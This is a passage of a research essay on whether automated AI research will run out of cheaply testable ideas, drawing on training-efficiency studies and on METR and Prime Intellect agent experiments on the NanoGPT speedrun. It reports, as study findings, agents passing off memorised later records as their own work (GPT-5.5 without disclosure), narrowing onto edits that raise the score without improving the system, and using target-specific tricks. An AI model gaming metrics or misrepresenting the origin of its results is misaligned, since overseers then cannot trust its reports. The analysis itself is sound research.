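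New ideas add to the stock, but the evidence for them is harder to interpret. Karpathy's agent found improvements that he had missed, but only by trying about 700 changes. A weaker model might have found most of them with as many attempts. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic changes cut a language model's training time by 1%. This result is useful, but a single success doesn't show whether earlier systems could have found the same changes.

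The new ideas may also be expensive to test. A model that understands neural networks better than its predecessors may propose radically different designs that only a large run can prove. Stronger models would then mostly add to the stock of ideas that are expensive to test. In the worked model, this makes a second acceleration more likely but does not prevent the pause before it.

### Reinforcement learning as a new area

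The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is the clearest recent example of a new method adding to the stock of cheaply testable ideas. A trained language model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, and further training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Chan and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of fast, checkable feedback and to training data that models generate themselves.

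At first, this further training was cheap compared with pre-training. Wen and colleagues report that pre-training accounted for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, also for much less than the cost of pre-training. A laboratory that already had a model like V3 could test ideas for this stage on the full-sized model, instead of guessing whether results from a small one would carry over.

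The low cost is evidence that reinforcement learning added to the stock of cheaply testable ideas, but it doesn't show how much. Estimating that would require counting the improvements researchers have since found in this stage and measuring the gain from each.

The cheap tests also depended on earlier, expensive pre-training runs that produced large models. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a model that already solves at least a few of the problems, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. A researcher who tried it on a very small model would probably have seen little or no benefit and might have dropped the idea. The worked model leaves out this connection. In it, progress on expensive ideas lowers the cost of tests but never creates new cheap ideas.

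A new area also has limits, because some of its ideas may be cheap to test and others expensive. In biology, for example, checking an answer may take a slow and costly laboratory experiment, as Chan and colleagues point out. And if a company scales up reinforcement learning until it costs as much as pre-training, a full-scale test of a new reinforcement learning idea will be as expensive as one for pre-training.

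In the same Forethought note, Davidson argues more broadly from such examples that a shortage of computing would block progress only if it limited every route to better AI. Developers could build better tools around a model, use data that models generate themselves, design cleverer experiments or extrapolate from small ones, and laboratories will use whichever route the shortage limits least. This is a strong argument against any fixed estimate of ρ. But automated researchers will first exhaust the route that needs the least computing, so the argument holds over many factors of ten only if new routes keep appearing.

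### How fast the stock has to refill

In the worked model, a single new area of cheaply testable ideas speeds up progress for a fairly short time. At month 16, one unit of the stock is left, r is 0.5 and progress is slowing. Suppose a new method then adds two units of equally cheaply testable ideas, enough by themselves for a sevenfold gain in efficiency. With three units left, r rises to 1.5 and progress speeds up again. The acceleration ends once S has risen another 2.7-fold, because r is then back to 1.

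The outcome is different if progress itself refills the stock. Suppose each unit of gain in ln S, whether from better models or new methods, brings f units of new cheap ideas. The stock then shrinks by only 1 − f for each unit of gain, and the feedback parameter becomes

r = γL / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5, the original stock of 5 eventually yields 10 units of gain, and acceleration lasts until S reaches about 3,000 instead of 20. If f is 1 or more, the stock never runs out. The only evidence on f so far is very indirect. Lu and colleagues found a pattern in computer science papers suggesting that AI breakthroughs add ideas without ending depletion, which fits an f between 0 and 1.

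| What changes | Effect in the worked model | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at a fixed capability get cheaper | γ near 1 | As long as S rises |
| Small runs predict ever larger ones | Higher γ | As long as x keeps growing |
| One better rule for extrapolation | Moves ideas from the expensive stock to the cheap one | Once |
| One improvement in judging ideas | More successes per test, so the stock runs out sooner | Until the same ideas are gone |
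| Stronger models propose new ideas | Larger cheap stock, if the ideas are cheap to test | Until those ideas are gone |
| A new method opens an area | Larger cheap stock | Until the area's cheap ideas are gone |

The value of γ probably varies between ideas. It should be close to 1 for changes whose value can be measured in a small model of fixed capability, such as many data filters and some optimizers. It should be close to 0 for changes whose value appears only near the frontier, unless extrapolation keeps improving. In the worked model, acceleration never returned when large tests kept requiring as much compute as before, no matter how many ideas that needed such tests were left. Under those conditions, a laboratory with fixed hardware would need new cheaply testable ideas to speed up again.

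## How much improvement depends on expensive tests

In the worked model, progress speeds up a second time only if the ideas that are expensive to test still offer enough improvement. Nobody can directly measure how much they offer, but researchers can ask how much of the benefit from improvements already used in language models would have shown up in a small training run.

### What small training runs show

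In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the modern features of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters one at a time and found that no single feature made training even twice as efficient. A newer way of encoding the positions of words, for example, made it 1.44 times as efficient.

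The gains also overlapped. Four of the features would together have made training 3.55 times as efficient if their effects had multiplied. The measured figure was 1.33 times using fitted trends, or 2.7 times using individual training curves. On a log scale, overlap removed between a fifth and three quarters of the gain. The overlap of a fifth tested in the worked model may therefore be too small.

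Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see which gains grow with scale. The four features gave almost the same gain at every size. The transformer itself did not. They compared it with the LSTM, an older type of network that it replaced, and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

C is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used in training, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's lead is how many times as much computing the LSTM needs to match its loss. Each tenfold rise in the transformer's computing therefore multiplies that lead by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The lead was 7.9 for a very small transformer and 29 for a larger one.

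The other scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The table extends all these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount used to train a typical notable model in 2023.

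| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap.

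The 12% may be too high because it includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work in which this gain grows with scale, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one estimate. With that figure, scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of the total instead of 88%.

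Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT results as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The current version of the study gives 2.1-fold for 2023 scale. Adding its rough allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces raises that to 2.4-fold. In logarithms, the comparison is

ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 0.405 / 0.916 ≈ 0.44

On this reading, 44% of frontier progress shows up in small runs, though the share depends on how small the runs are. Forethought used an earlier version of the study, in which the gain was 155-fold at 10^18 operations and 21,400-fold at the frontier. Those figures give a share of 51%.

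Slow progress at small scale may also reflect a lack of effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, the same rate they give for the frontier.

### Why 44% is not the share of cheap ideas

A single small run understates an improvement whose benefit grows with scale, but several runs of different sizes can show that growth. The final experiments behind the MIT study took three days on eight chips, which was enough to show that the transformer beats the LSTM and that its lead widens with scale. An idea can therefore be cheap to test even if most of its benefit appears only in large runs. If everything except the better balance of model size and data counts as cheaply testable, including the transformer, then cheaply testable ideas account for 84% of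 past progress.

Such tests look easier in hindsight than they were, because Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to try and could use tuning methods that the field had taken years to develop.

Small runs can also show the wrong trend. For the change from Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's, the study derives a formula for the gain M at C operations:

M = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

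This gives a gain of 2.6-fold at 10^16 operations, only 1.07-fold at 10^18, 3.7-fold at 2023 scale and about 18-fold at 10^24. A researcher who compared only the first two scales would expect the benefit to vanish. The formula assumes that the Chinchilla law holds exactly at every scale, so the numbers are only illustrative, but an idea with this pattern would be expensive to test even for a careful laboratory.

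The worked model gives very different results for 44% and 84%. Suppose the remaining ideas divide between cheap and expensive in the same proportion as past ones, with a cheap stock of 5, expensive tests that cost 20 times as much, and a test-cost exponent γ of 0.5. If 44% of the total is cheap, the expensive stock is 6.3, and progress accelerates after the pause almost to its earlier peak. If 84% is cheap, the expensive stock is about 0.95, and progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates again only if the cheap share is below 74%.

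Past progress is also a poor guide to what remains because so much of it came from one change, the transformer. Excluding the transformer, the gains in the table come to less than tenfold. One example isn't enough to estimate how often ideas with such a large effect occur.

### What the original experiments cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated more directly how much computing tests use. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the computing used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The table groups his estimates.

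| Operations used | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Ways to spread training over many chips |
| 10^18 to 10^20 | 5 | Transformer, AdamW |
| 10^20 to 10^22 | 10 | Removing duplicated text, newer activation function |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 12 | Chinchilla balance, predicting several words at once |

Most of the nine innovations that need negligible computing do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody needs to train a model to check that the result is as good. Many of them still need hundreds or thousands of chips for a short time, which a large AI company would have but a university would not.

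The costs in Barnett's estimates span more than five orders of magnitude, with no obvious gap. In the worked model, a pause happens only if some range of test costs contains few good ideas, so the estimates are some evidence against a long pause. But Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one improved efficiency, so the innovations in some range of costs could still have added little.

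The transformer was among the innovations that used the least computing, at 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design used about 3,000 times as much. Even the innovation that used the most, at 3.9 × 10^23 operations, took at most about 4% of the computing of a leading training run in 2025.

But researchers may have used more computing than their tests required. The paper that introduced line-by-line removal of duplicated text used about 70 times as much computing as the transformer paper, although two small models may be enough to show that deduplication works. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to run the smallest adequate experiment.

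Other omissions make Barnett's figures too low. He left out failed experiments and often left out later papers that checked whether an innovation still worked in larger models. If only 3% of tests succeed, as in the worked model, finding one success takes about 33 tests.

Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computing, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, according to a figure cited in the MIT study. Published innovations therefore used a shrinking fraction of a large training run. This suggests that tests don't always have to keep pace with the largest models, but the evidence is weak because researchers may publish only the ideas they have enough computing to test.

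### Changes that make small models worse

A laboratory that screens ideas on small models could reject one that would help a large model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues looked for such cases in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They classified each of seven advances as either compute-dependent (most of the benefit comes at large scale) or compute-independent. They estimated the gains from published results, then tested five of the advances on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

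| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Measured at 50 million | Measured at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
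| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Sparse attention lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words, which reduces computation on long texts. It almost halved training efficiency in the smaller model but left it roughly unchanged in the larger one, so a laboratory that had tested only the smaller model would probably have dropped it.

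If the published gains multiply, the compute-independent advances account for only 11% to 14% of the total gain on a log scale. That is close to the 12% in the MIT study, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the transformer dominates both calculations.

The experiments support the classification less well than the table suggests. Neither compute-dependent change produced a measured gain in training efficiency, even in the larger model. Yet with either change, the larger model finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a figure above 1 under the paper's own definition. Sanderson and colleagues call rotary encoding and layer normalisation compute-independent, but the gains from both shrank with scale. The combined gain from these two and FlashAttention fell from 3.5-fold in the smaller model to 1.8-fold in the larger one. The experiments covered only two model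 sizes and stopped training early, so they can't show whether that decline would continue.

A training test would miss the benefit of multi-query attention, for example. This change shares stored calculations between parts of the network, which does little for training but cut the time to generate each word about 12-fold in the original experiments. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent partly because this saving matters more in large models. A researcher could still measure the saving with little compute by running a model instead of training one.

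### Pre-training, data, post-training and running costs

Almost all the evidence so far comes from pre-training, and even there estimates vary widely. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI collects estimates with error ranges that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both contributed, but isn't sure either explains the numbers.

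| Area | Cost of a test | What is known about the room left |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training methods | From hours on a few chips to more than 10^23 operations | One change produced most past gains, so past rates say little |
| Data quality | Often low, but gains may fade at scale | Perhaps the largest recent source of gains; no known limit |
| Post-training | Low compared with pre-training, once a capable model exists | Single changes have been worth 5- to 30-fold; no reliable annual rate |
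| Cost of running models | Mostly low | Hardware limits some gains, and others depend on better large models |

If most progress came from data, the stock of cheaply testable ideas could be much larger than the work on network designs suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better models and better data. For models, they went from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model with a better optimiser and many other changes. For data, they went from about 9 billion pieces of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to much larger and better filtered collections. They write that, on a naive interpretation, better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Models also kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which Epoch AI gives as another reason to take data seriously.

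Data filters are not always cheap to test, however. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps when computing power is scarce but that it is best not to filter at all when there is enough. If that is right, small tests of data filters like those in idea A could overstate their value in large runs. The MIT study also found conflicting evidence on the size of the gains. A tenfold improvement was claimed for one new data set, but most older web collections in the same comparison were within threefold of each other.

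Post-training depends on already having a capable model, as the reinforcement learning example showed. Epoch AI adds that training GPT-2 on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory that already has a capable model could continue post-training work, but it could not test ideas that need a more capable model than those chips can train.

The cost of running models has also fallen quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that it falls about threefold a year, and attributes most of the decline to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation is fairly cheap to test, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

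AI companies could settle much of this from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Nobody outside the company knows how that 90% was divided between large and small tests, or between pre-training and the other areas.

### The ideas nobody tested

Every estimate in this section comes from ideas that someone had the resources to test. The estimates leave out ideas that needed more computing power than any laboratory had, and ideas that failed in small models and were never tried in larger ones. The historical record therefore understates, by an unknown amount, how many ideas need expensive tests.

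This error can make expensive ideas look like a small share of the remaining improvements when they are most of them. Suppose there are 200 equally valuable ideas, half cheap to test and half expensive, and researchers have tested 80 of the cheap ones and 10 of the expensive ones. Expensive ideas then make up 11% of the known improvements but 82% of those still to be found. Correcting the error would require knowing what fraction of each kind researchers had already tried, which is unknown.

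The record also omits the backlog of ideas that are cheap to test but take a lot of work, which automated researchers would test first. Both omissions affect how far the record understates the ratio of expensive to cheap ideas.

Growth in computing gives a partial check, because it lets researchers test ideas that were previously out of reach. Seven of Barnett's innovations used more than 10^23 operations, all from 2022 or later. If they needed that much, then there were still many ideas that only large experiments could test, and someone who made the same list in 2021 would have missed all seven. But some may have been testable years earlier with much smaller experiments, as deduplication probably was. Repeating the original tests with as little computing as possible would show which innovations needed that much.

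## What agents' research results show about depletion

If researchers are running out of cheaply testable ideas, the effect should appear first where they have tested the most of them. The best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text until its loss falls to 3.28. They can change almost everything else, including the network design, the optimiser and the low-level code, and each record becomes the starting point for the next. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Because a full-scale test takes minutes, the contest draws only on cheaply testable ideas.

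### What people paid for each improvement

METR estimated how much human labour went into the records. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, and had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six were too low, so METR scaled every estimate up by 58%. The total came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

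| | Before about record 19 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Training time | 45 minutes to just over 3 | just over 3 minutes to 1.4 |
| Gain in natural logarithms | about 2.6 | about 0.84 |
| Labour for a 1% gain | about $200 | about $2,500 |

Dividing these totals by the number of records gives roughly 20 hours per record in both periods. A 1% gain took more hours in the later period because the average gain per record shrank from about 0.15 to 0.013, measured in natural logarithms.

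The change came when contestants ran out of published techniques to copy. In an earlier note, METR classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Almost all of the first 20 imported or adapted existing work, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Muon alone accounts for about half of the speedup from invented ideas, measured on a log scale.

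This looks more like a single step up, as researchers move from one stock of ideas to another, than a steady rise. Under the Jones law with a difficulty exponent β of 1, the effort needed for a gain would have risen 2.3-fold between record 19 and record 82. METR finds no clear rise and puts β near zero for this period, though it doubts that the effort would stay flat over a wider range. In the worked model, too, the effort needed for a gain rises as one stock runs out, then levels off once researchers turn to a larger one. But the step in the contest is not evidence of a move to expensive tests, because every idea there was cheap to test. Contestants moved from ideas that took little labour to ideas that took more.

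A flat cost doesn't rule out slow depletion either. In the worked model, the cost of a gain is inversely proportional to the stock left. If the stock had been 1 at record 19, only 0.16 would remain after gains of 0.84, and each gain would now cost about six times as much. METR would probably have noticed that. But if the stock had been 5, the cost would have risen by only a fifth, and METR could easily have missed that with such rough estimates. The contributors also said that the remaining ideas were harder to find but that their own tools and intuition had improved, and these two changes may have cancelled out.

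The early figure of $200 leaves out most of the work behind the imported techniques, because other researchers had already done it. Counting that work might remove the step. For someone deciding what to try next, though, published techniques are cheap, however much work went into inventing them. The later figure also leaves out some work. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussion for 18 records, or about 28 hours a record. That is more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records.

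Computing was a small part of the cost. The same contributor spent about $3,000 of his own money on it, or roughly $170 a record, while the labour for a typical record cost about $3,600. One of the two told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Cheap automated labour should help most in this situation.

### What $10,000 of agent research bought

In July 2026, METR reported on six AI models that it had run on the contest as autonomous agents. Each agent started from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. It had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on experiments and its own running costs. Training times vary from run to run, so METR told the agents to explore with a few runs and confirm promising changes with eight. Afterwards, METR did at least 40 runs of its own for every version that an agent claimed was an improvement.

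METR used these runs to estimate each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than the agent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent improvements disappeared on re-testing. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table gives the results for the two best models, including their horizons if a 1% gain costs people less or more than $2,500.

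| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon at $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon is therefore very sensitive to the estimate of human costs. The $14,400 figure is also more than any agent spent, so it holds only if Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more after spending its $10,000 budget.

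METR's central estimate is that $10,000 of human labour produces a gain of about 4%, more than two and a half times what Opus 4.8 achieved. The newer agents' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. The cost of a further gain of the same size therefore rose in proportion to what the agent had already spent.

People did not face the same rise in cost, although they were running the same cheap tests on much the same code. By July, the human record was already ahead of the agents' final versions. The contest therefore still had cheaply testable ideas left, and the agents' falling returns show only that the agents had used up most of the ones they could find.

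The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' ideas and would have accepted about 70% of them, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent found by measuring how long each training step took. He rejected tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", in his words, and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

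Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, compared with about 5% for the contributor who had spent $3,000. METR thinks its set-up was partly responsible, because the agents had constant access to all 32 chips and probably used them wastefully. But even in an efficient set-up, computing should make up a larger share of the cost when labour becomes cheap.

### Agents and published techniques

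Agents have done much better on less heavily optimised code. Karpathy's two-day autoresearch experiment used his own project, nanochat. Fortune (2026) reported that the 11% gain was on a larger model than the one the agent had worked on. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent found its improvements on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on a 24-layer model, cutting its training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

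That gain is seven or eight times what Opus 4.8 achieved from record 78, and it came from code that far fewer people had worked on. Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through network design changes that others had already tested.

*Athanor* (2026) shows how far known methods can go when nobody has yet applied them to a particular model. Four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 post-training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They relied on known methods and fixed problems as they found them through measurement. The model's score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own finished version.

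This ability is fairly recent. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that the leading reasoning models of 2025 struggled to reproduce existing speedrun records even with detailed hints. As agents have improved, published techniques that nobody had the time to apply have become a large new source of gains. But people used up the same source in the first 20 records of the speedrun, and each 1% gain then took them about twelve times as much effort. An agent's first results on a new project may therefore be poor predictors of its later ones.

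AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is about as large as the agents' gains from record 78, but detecting depletion requires data on a series of gains and the resources spent on each.

### How far newer models get

The AI company Prime Intellect ran two experiments on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. Contestants can change the optimiser and its settings but not the network or the data. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in spring 2026. They reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990, mostly by combining methods that people had recently published.

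In one phase, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline. The agents also depended on new human records to keep improving. By August, someone had claimed a record of 2,600 steps, 11% fewer than the agents' best. So when the agents' search for new ideas failed, there were still large improvements to find with tests that took equally little compute.

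The second experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, ran 18 models a total of 153 times without internet access. All started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. The table shows the best run for each of six models. The last column shows how much of the gap between 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600 each run closed.

| Model | Best after one day | Final best | Days | Steps saved on day 1 | Steps saved per day afterwards | Gap closed |
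|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 56 | – | 8% |

The five models in the table that kept improving after the first day all slowed down, most of all Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One model outside the table, Qwen3.8 Max, sped up, saving 65 steps on the first day and 105 on the second. A slowdown in a single run isn't enough to show that the ideas were running out, because models with the same starting point and the same cost per test ended with very different results. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared models after equal numbers of experiments, so running more experiments doesn't fully explain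 the gap.

METR's two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are thus well behind newer models on this track, and the horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 are probably out of date. But Prime Intellect started its agents far behind the human record. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and every idea that worked resembled a published one. The results show that newer models are much better at finding and combining known improvements, which is a different skill from extending a record that already includes them.

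According to Prime Intellect, almost all of the weaker models found the same winning ideas, but many then discarded them after a single noisy run or because of their own coding errors, so a lack of ideas wasn't usually why they failed. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change this way. In the worked model, these mistakes correspond to a lower success rate per test. Better experimental technique gets more out of the same stock of ideas without adding to it.

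Some evidence suggests that progress can refill the stock of testable ideas. Stronger models went back to ideas that had failed earlier, because a change to the recipe can make an old idea useful. Opus 5 returned to one optimiser setting and got a new record. Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps, about 1%. But a new method also made two of Kimi K3's earlier improvements useless. Nobody has measured whether such interactions add more ideas than they remove.

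### Software, noise and memory

Some of the falling returns might come from a poor harness, the software through which a model runs commands and keeps notes. METR expects that a more efficient harness would make the same gains much cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the best result. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on the optimiser track by running each of three models in two harnesses. The harness changed how the models worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, ran about six times as many small side experiments per training run in one harness as in the other. But the harness had little effect on the final records compared with the noise between runs. Each combination had only two or three runs, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

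Noise is a more serious problem because it matters more as the gains shrink. To detect a gain half as large with the same confidence, a researcher needs about four times as many runs. Eight runs at record 78 take about 11 minutes of training in total, and METR's 40 runs take 57 minutes, which is longer than the single 45-minute run at the start of the contest.

The test-cost exponent γ for the speedrun is therefore lower than the fall in record times implies. Suppose one run was enough to confirm an early improvement and eight are necessary now. Training has become about 32 times as fast, but the compute needed for a test would have fallen only about fourfold, so γ would be about 0.4 instead of 1. Starting the two recipes being compared from the same random numbers can avoid some of this loss, because it makes the comparison much less noisy. The agent discovered this in 42 of about 100 runs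 that Prime Intellect examined.

An agent can look better at research than it is if it remembers published improvements. METR first started its agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 openly planned to apply "known speedrun improvements" from later records, and GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to three later records without mentioning them. METR then chose record 78 as the starting point because no model showed any knowledge of later records when asked.

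OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun itself. METR thinks such training would make an agent do very well at first, which would overstate how useful the agent would be on a new problem. Record 78 also includes earlier work by agents. The contest's official history partly credits agents with four records, including number 72, so the new agents may have had fewer easy improvements left to find.

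### Agents rewarded for their results

An agent can also appear to run out of ideas because its training taught it to propose only a few. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better changes to the speedrun's code. In each round, the model proposed 128 ideas, and other software implemented each one and ran the resulting training code for 25 minutes. The reward was higher when the loss was lower, and zero when the code failed to run.

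After 68 rounds, the average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round was no better than before. Two simple ideas, replacing one standard network layer with another and averaging several saved copies of the model, accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 by the end.

This can't be because some ideas took longer to test, since every idea got the same training time. Si and colleagues found that ideas the model had thought about for longer more often failed to run. They suspect that these ideas were more complex, and that the model learned to avoid them because ideas that failed to run got no reward.

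*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used this result to test whether language models would choose the same next step as a human researcher. Opus 4.5 chose to change what the training rewards. GPT-OSS 120B made the same choice as the researcher, which was to first improve the coding agent so that it could carry out more complex ideas. On either view, the trained model stopped proposing harder ideas for reasons unrelated to how many good ones were left.

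Si and colleagues also tried a method similar to AlphaEvolve's, which gives a model the results of earlier ideas and has it propose new ones without retraining. Over ten rounds, Opus 4.5 kept improving, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. The best recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record at the time was 2.1 minutes. On a log scale, the search achieved about a fifth of the improvement that people had already achieved with equally cheap tests.

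*Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in agents that repeatedly edit and test code. They settle on a few kinds of edit that reliably improve the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system. By contrast, *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) claims that an agent trained with reinforcement learning on nanochat was still improving after a week. It also gives a proof that such an agent reaches the best result in its "reachable configuration space". Depletion depends on the size of that space, which the proof doesn't give.

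A company that trained its automated researchers in this way could see their returns fall to nothing while many cheaply testable ideas remained. It might then start running expensive tests too early, or buy more chips when it needed to train the researchers with a different reward.

### From a two-minute run to a frontier model

Every test in the speedrun takes little compute, so the contest is a good place to see how returns fall as cheaply testable ideas run out. It doesn't show how many ideas need larger tests or how much more compute those tests take. An agent that has run out of small improvements can't move on to larger tests, because the rules fix the target, the hardware and, on Prime Intellect's track, the network. The contest also doesn't count benefits that appear only in much larger models, although scale-dependent improvements account for most past progress by the MIT estimates.

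Some results carry over to larger models, as Muon and Karpathy's improvements did. But Si and colleagues did not test their agents' ideas on larger models, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun would scale up.

The speedrun is probably easier for agents than frontier research in one respect and harder in another. Agents have a single number to improve and a quick, reliable way to measure it, whereas frontier research often involves trade-offs between several goals and results that take weeks. METR warns that this simplification could overstate how useful agents are. But dozens of people had worked on the recipe for almost two years before METR's agents started. Few parts of a frontier company's work have had so many people competing to improve one short program. A new area such as reinforcement learning for reasoning may be more like the speedrun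 in mid-2024, when a 1% gain cost $200.

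## How to tell depletion from other causes of a slowdown

A frontier company's automated research could slow down because it has run out of cheaply testable ideas, but several other problems would also slow it. The pace of research is the number of tests multiplied by the average gain per test, so recording the two separately can help distinguish the causes.

The share of tested ideas that succeed shows whether a slowdown comes from rarer good ideas or from fewer tests. Suppose a laboratory confirms 30 improvements a month from 1,000 cheap tests, and a year later only 15 a month of the same size. If it now runs 500 tests a month, 3% still succeed, so the slowdown comes from running fewer tests. If it runs 2,000, fewer than 1% succeed, so good ideas have become rarer. The laboratory should calculate this rate per idea rather than per training run, because smaller gains take more runs to confirm.

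### Signs of each cause

If cheaply testable ideas are running out, the gain per cheap test should fall while cheap tests stay plentiful and the gain per expensive test holds steady, as in the worked model.

| Cause | Gain per cheap test | Number of tests | Gain per expensive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion of cheap ideas | Falls | Cheap tests stay plentiful | Steady |
| Scarce computing for experiments | Steady or higher | Falls, and the queue grows | Steady or higher |
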